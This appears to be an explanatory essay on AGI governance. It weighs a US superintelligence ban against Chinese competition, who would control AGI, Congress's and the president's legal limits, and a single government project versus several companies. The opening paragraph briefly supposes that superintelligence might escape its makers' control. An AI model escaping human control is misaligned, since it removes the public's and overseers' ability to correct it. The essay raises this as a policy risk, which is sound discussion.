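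The obvious objection to an American ban is that China would remain free to build superintelligence first. Supporters have two reasonable replies. First, Washington can't credibly offer Beijing a limit that it has no legal power to impose on its own companies, so a domestic law might have to come first. Second, if superintelligence is likely to escape its makers' control, a second country racing to build it makes everyone less safe, whatever the first does. Neither reply will persuade someone who thinks the first country to build superintelligence will be able to control it. A law that took effect only when China adopted a matching one would meet much of the objection, but the United States would then have to verify China's compliance.

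### Who would hold AGI

If an American company built AGI tomorrow, its executives would decide who could use it and for what, at least at first. The president might try to take it over, but there are legal limits. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. A president could avoid these limits by making a deal with the company, which might worry the public more than a seizure.

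Congress has the best claim to decide, but it is the slowest to act. It funded the Manhattan Project when only a few of its members knew about it. A year after Hiroshima, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put atomic weapons production under a civilian commission, with a congressional committee to oversee it. A similar delay could be far too long if AGI sped up research.

No option for overseeing AI has broad support among voters. In a Fox News poll, 28% chose the industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and only 11% the president.

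Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that no start-up could handle superintelligence and expected a government project by 2027 or 2028. A state-run project could have military-grade security against theft. It would also end the race among American companies, leaving more room for caution. And it would make an agreement with China easier to carry out, since the government would control the work it was promising to limit.

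The main argument against a single AGI project is that whoever ran it would face no rival at home. Hadshar and Davidson, in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), lean against centralisation largely for this reason. With several companies developing AGI, an executive or president who tried to seize power would face competitors with comparable AI. Amadori and colleagues add that a state that wins the race might not stay stable. With a single project, one mistake could also be repeated everywhere, and Beijing would probably take the project as proof that Washington was serious about racing.

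The security argument is strong, but it doesn't require the government to own the AI. Congress could set security standards for private companies, send in inspectors, and require approval from more than one branch of government before the armed forces or the police used AGI. Decisions would be slower than under a single chain of command, and in peacetime that delay is much of the purpose. These rules would have to be in place before AGI arrived, because afterwards the people who controlled it would have little reason to share that control.

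China's leaders could take over a company's AGI with far less legal trouble than American leaders could. They would then have to trust the few people who operated it, with no independent court or legislature to appeal to if those people turned on them. When negotiating an agreement, though, Beijing may worry more about America's institutions than its own. A US treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. A president can often make a lesser agreement alone, but the next president can usually abandon it, so it would be a poor exchange for any concession China couldn't reverse.
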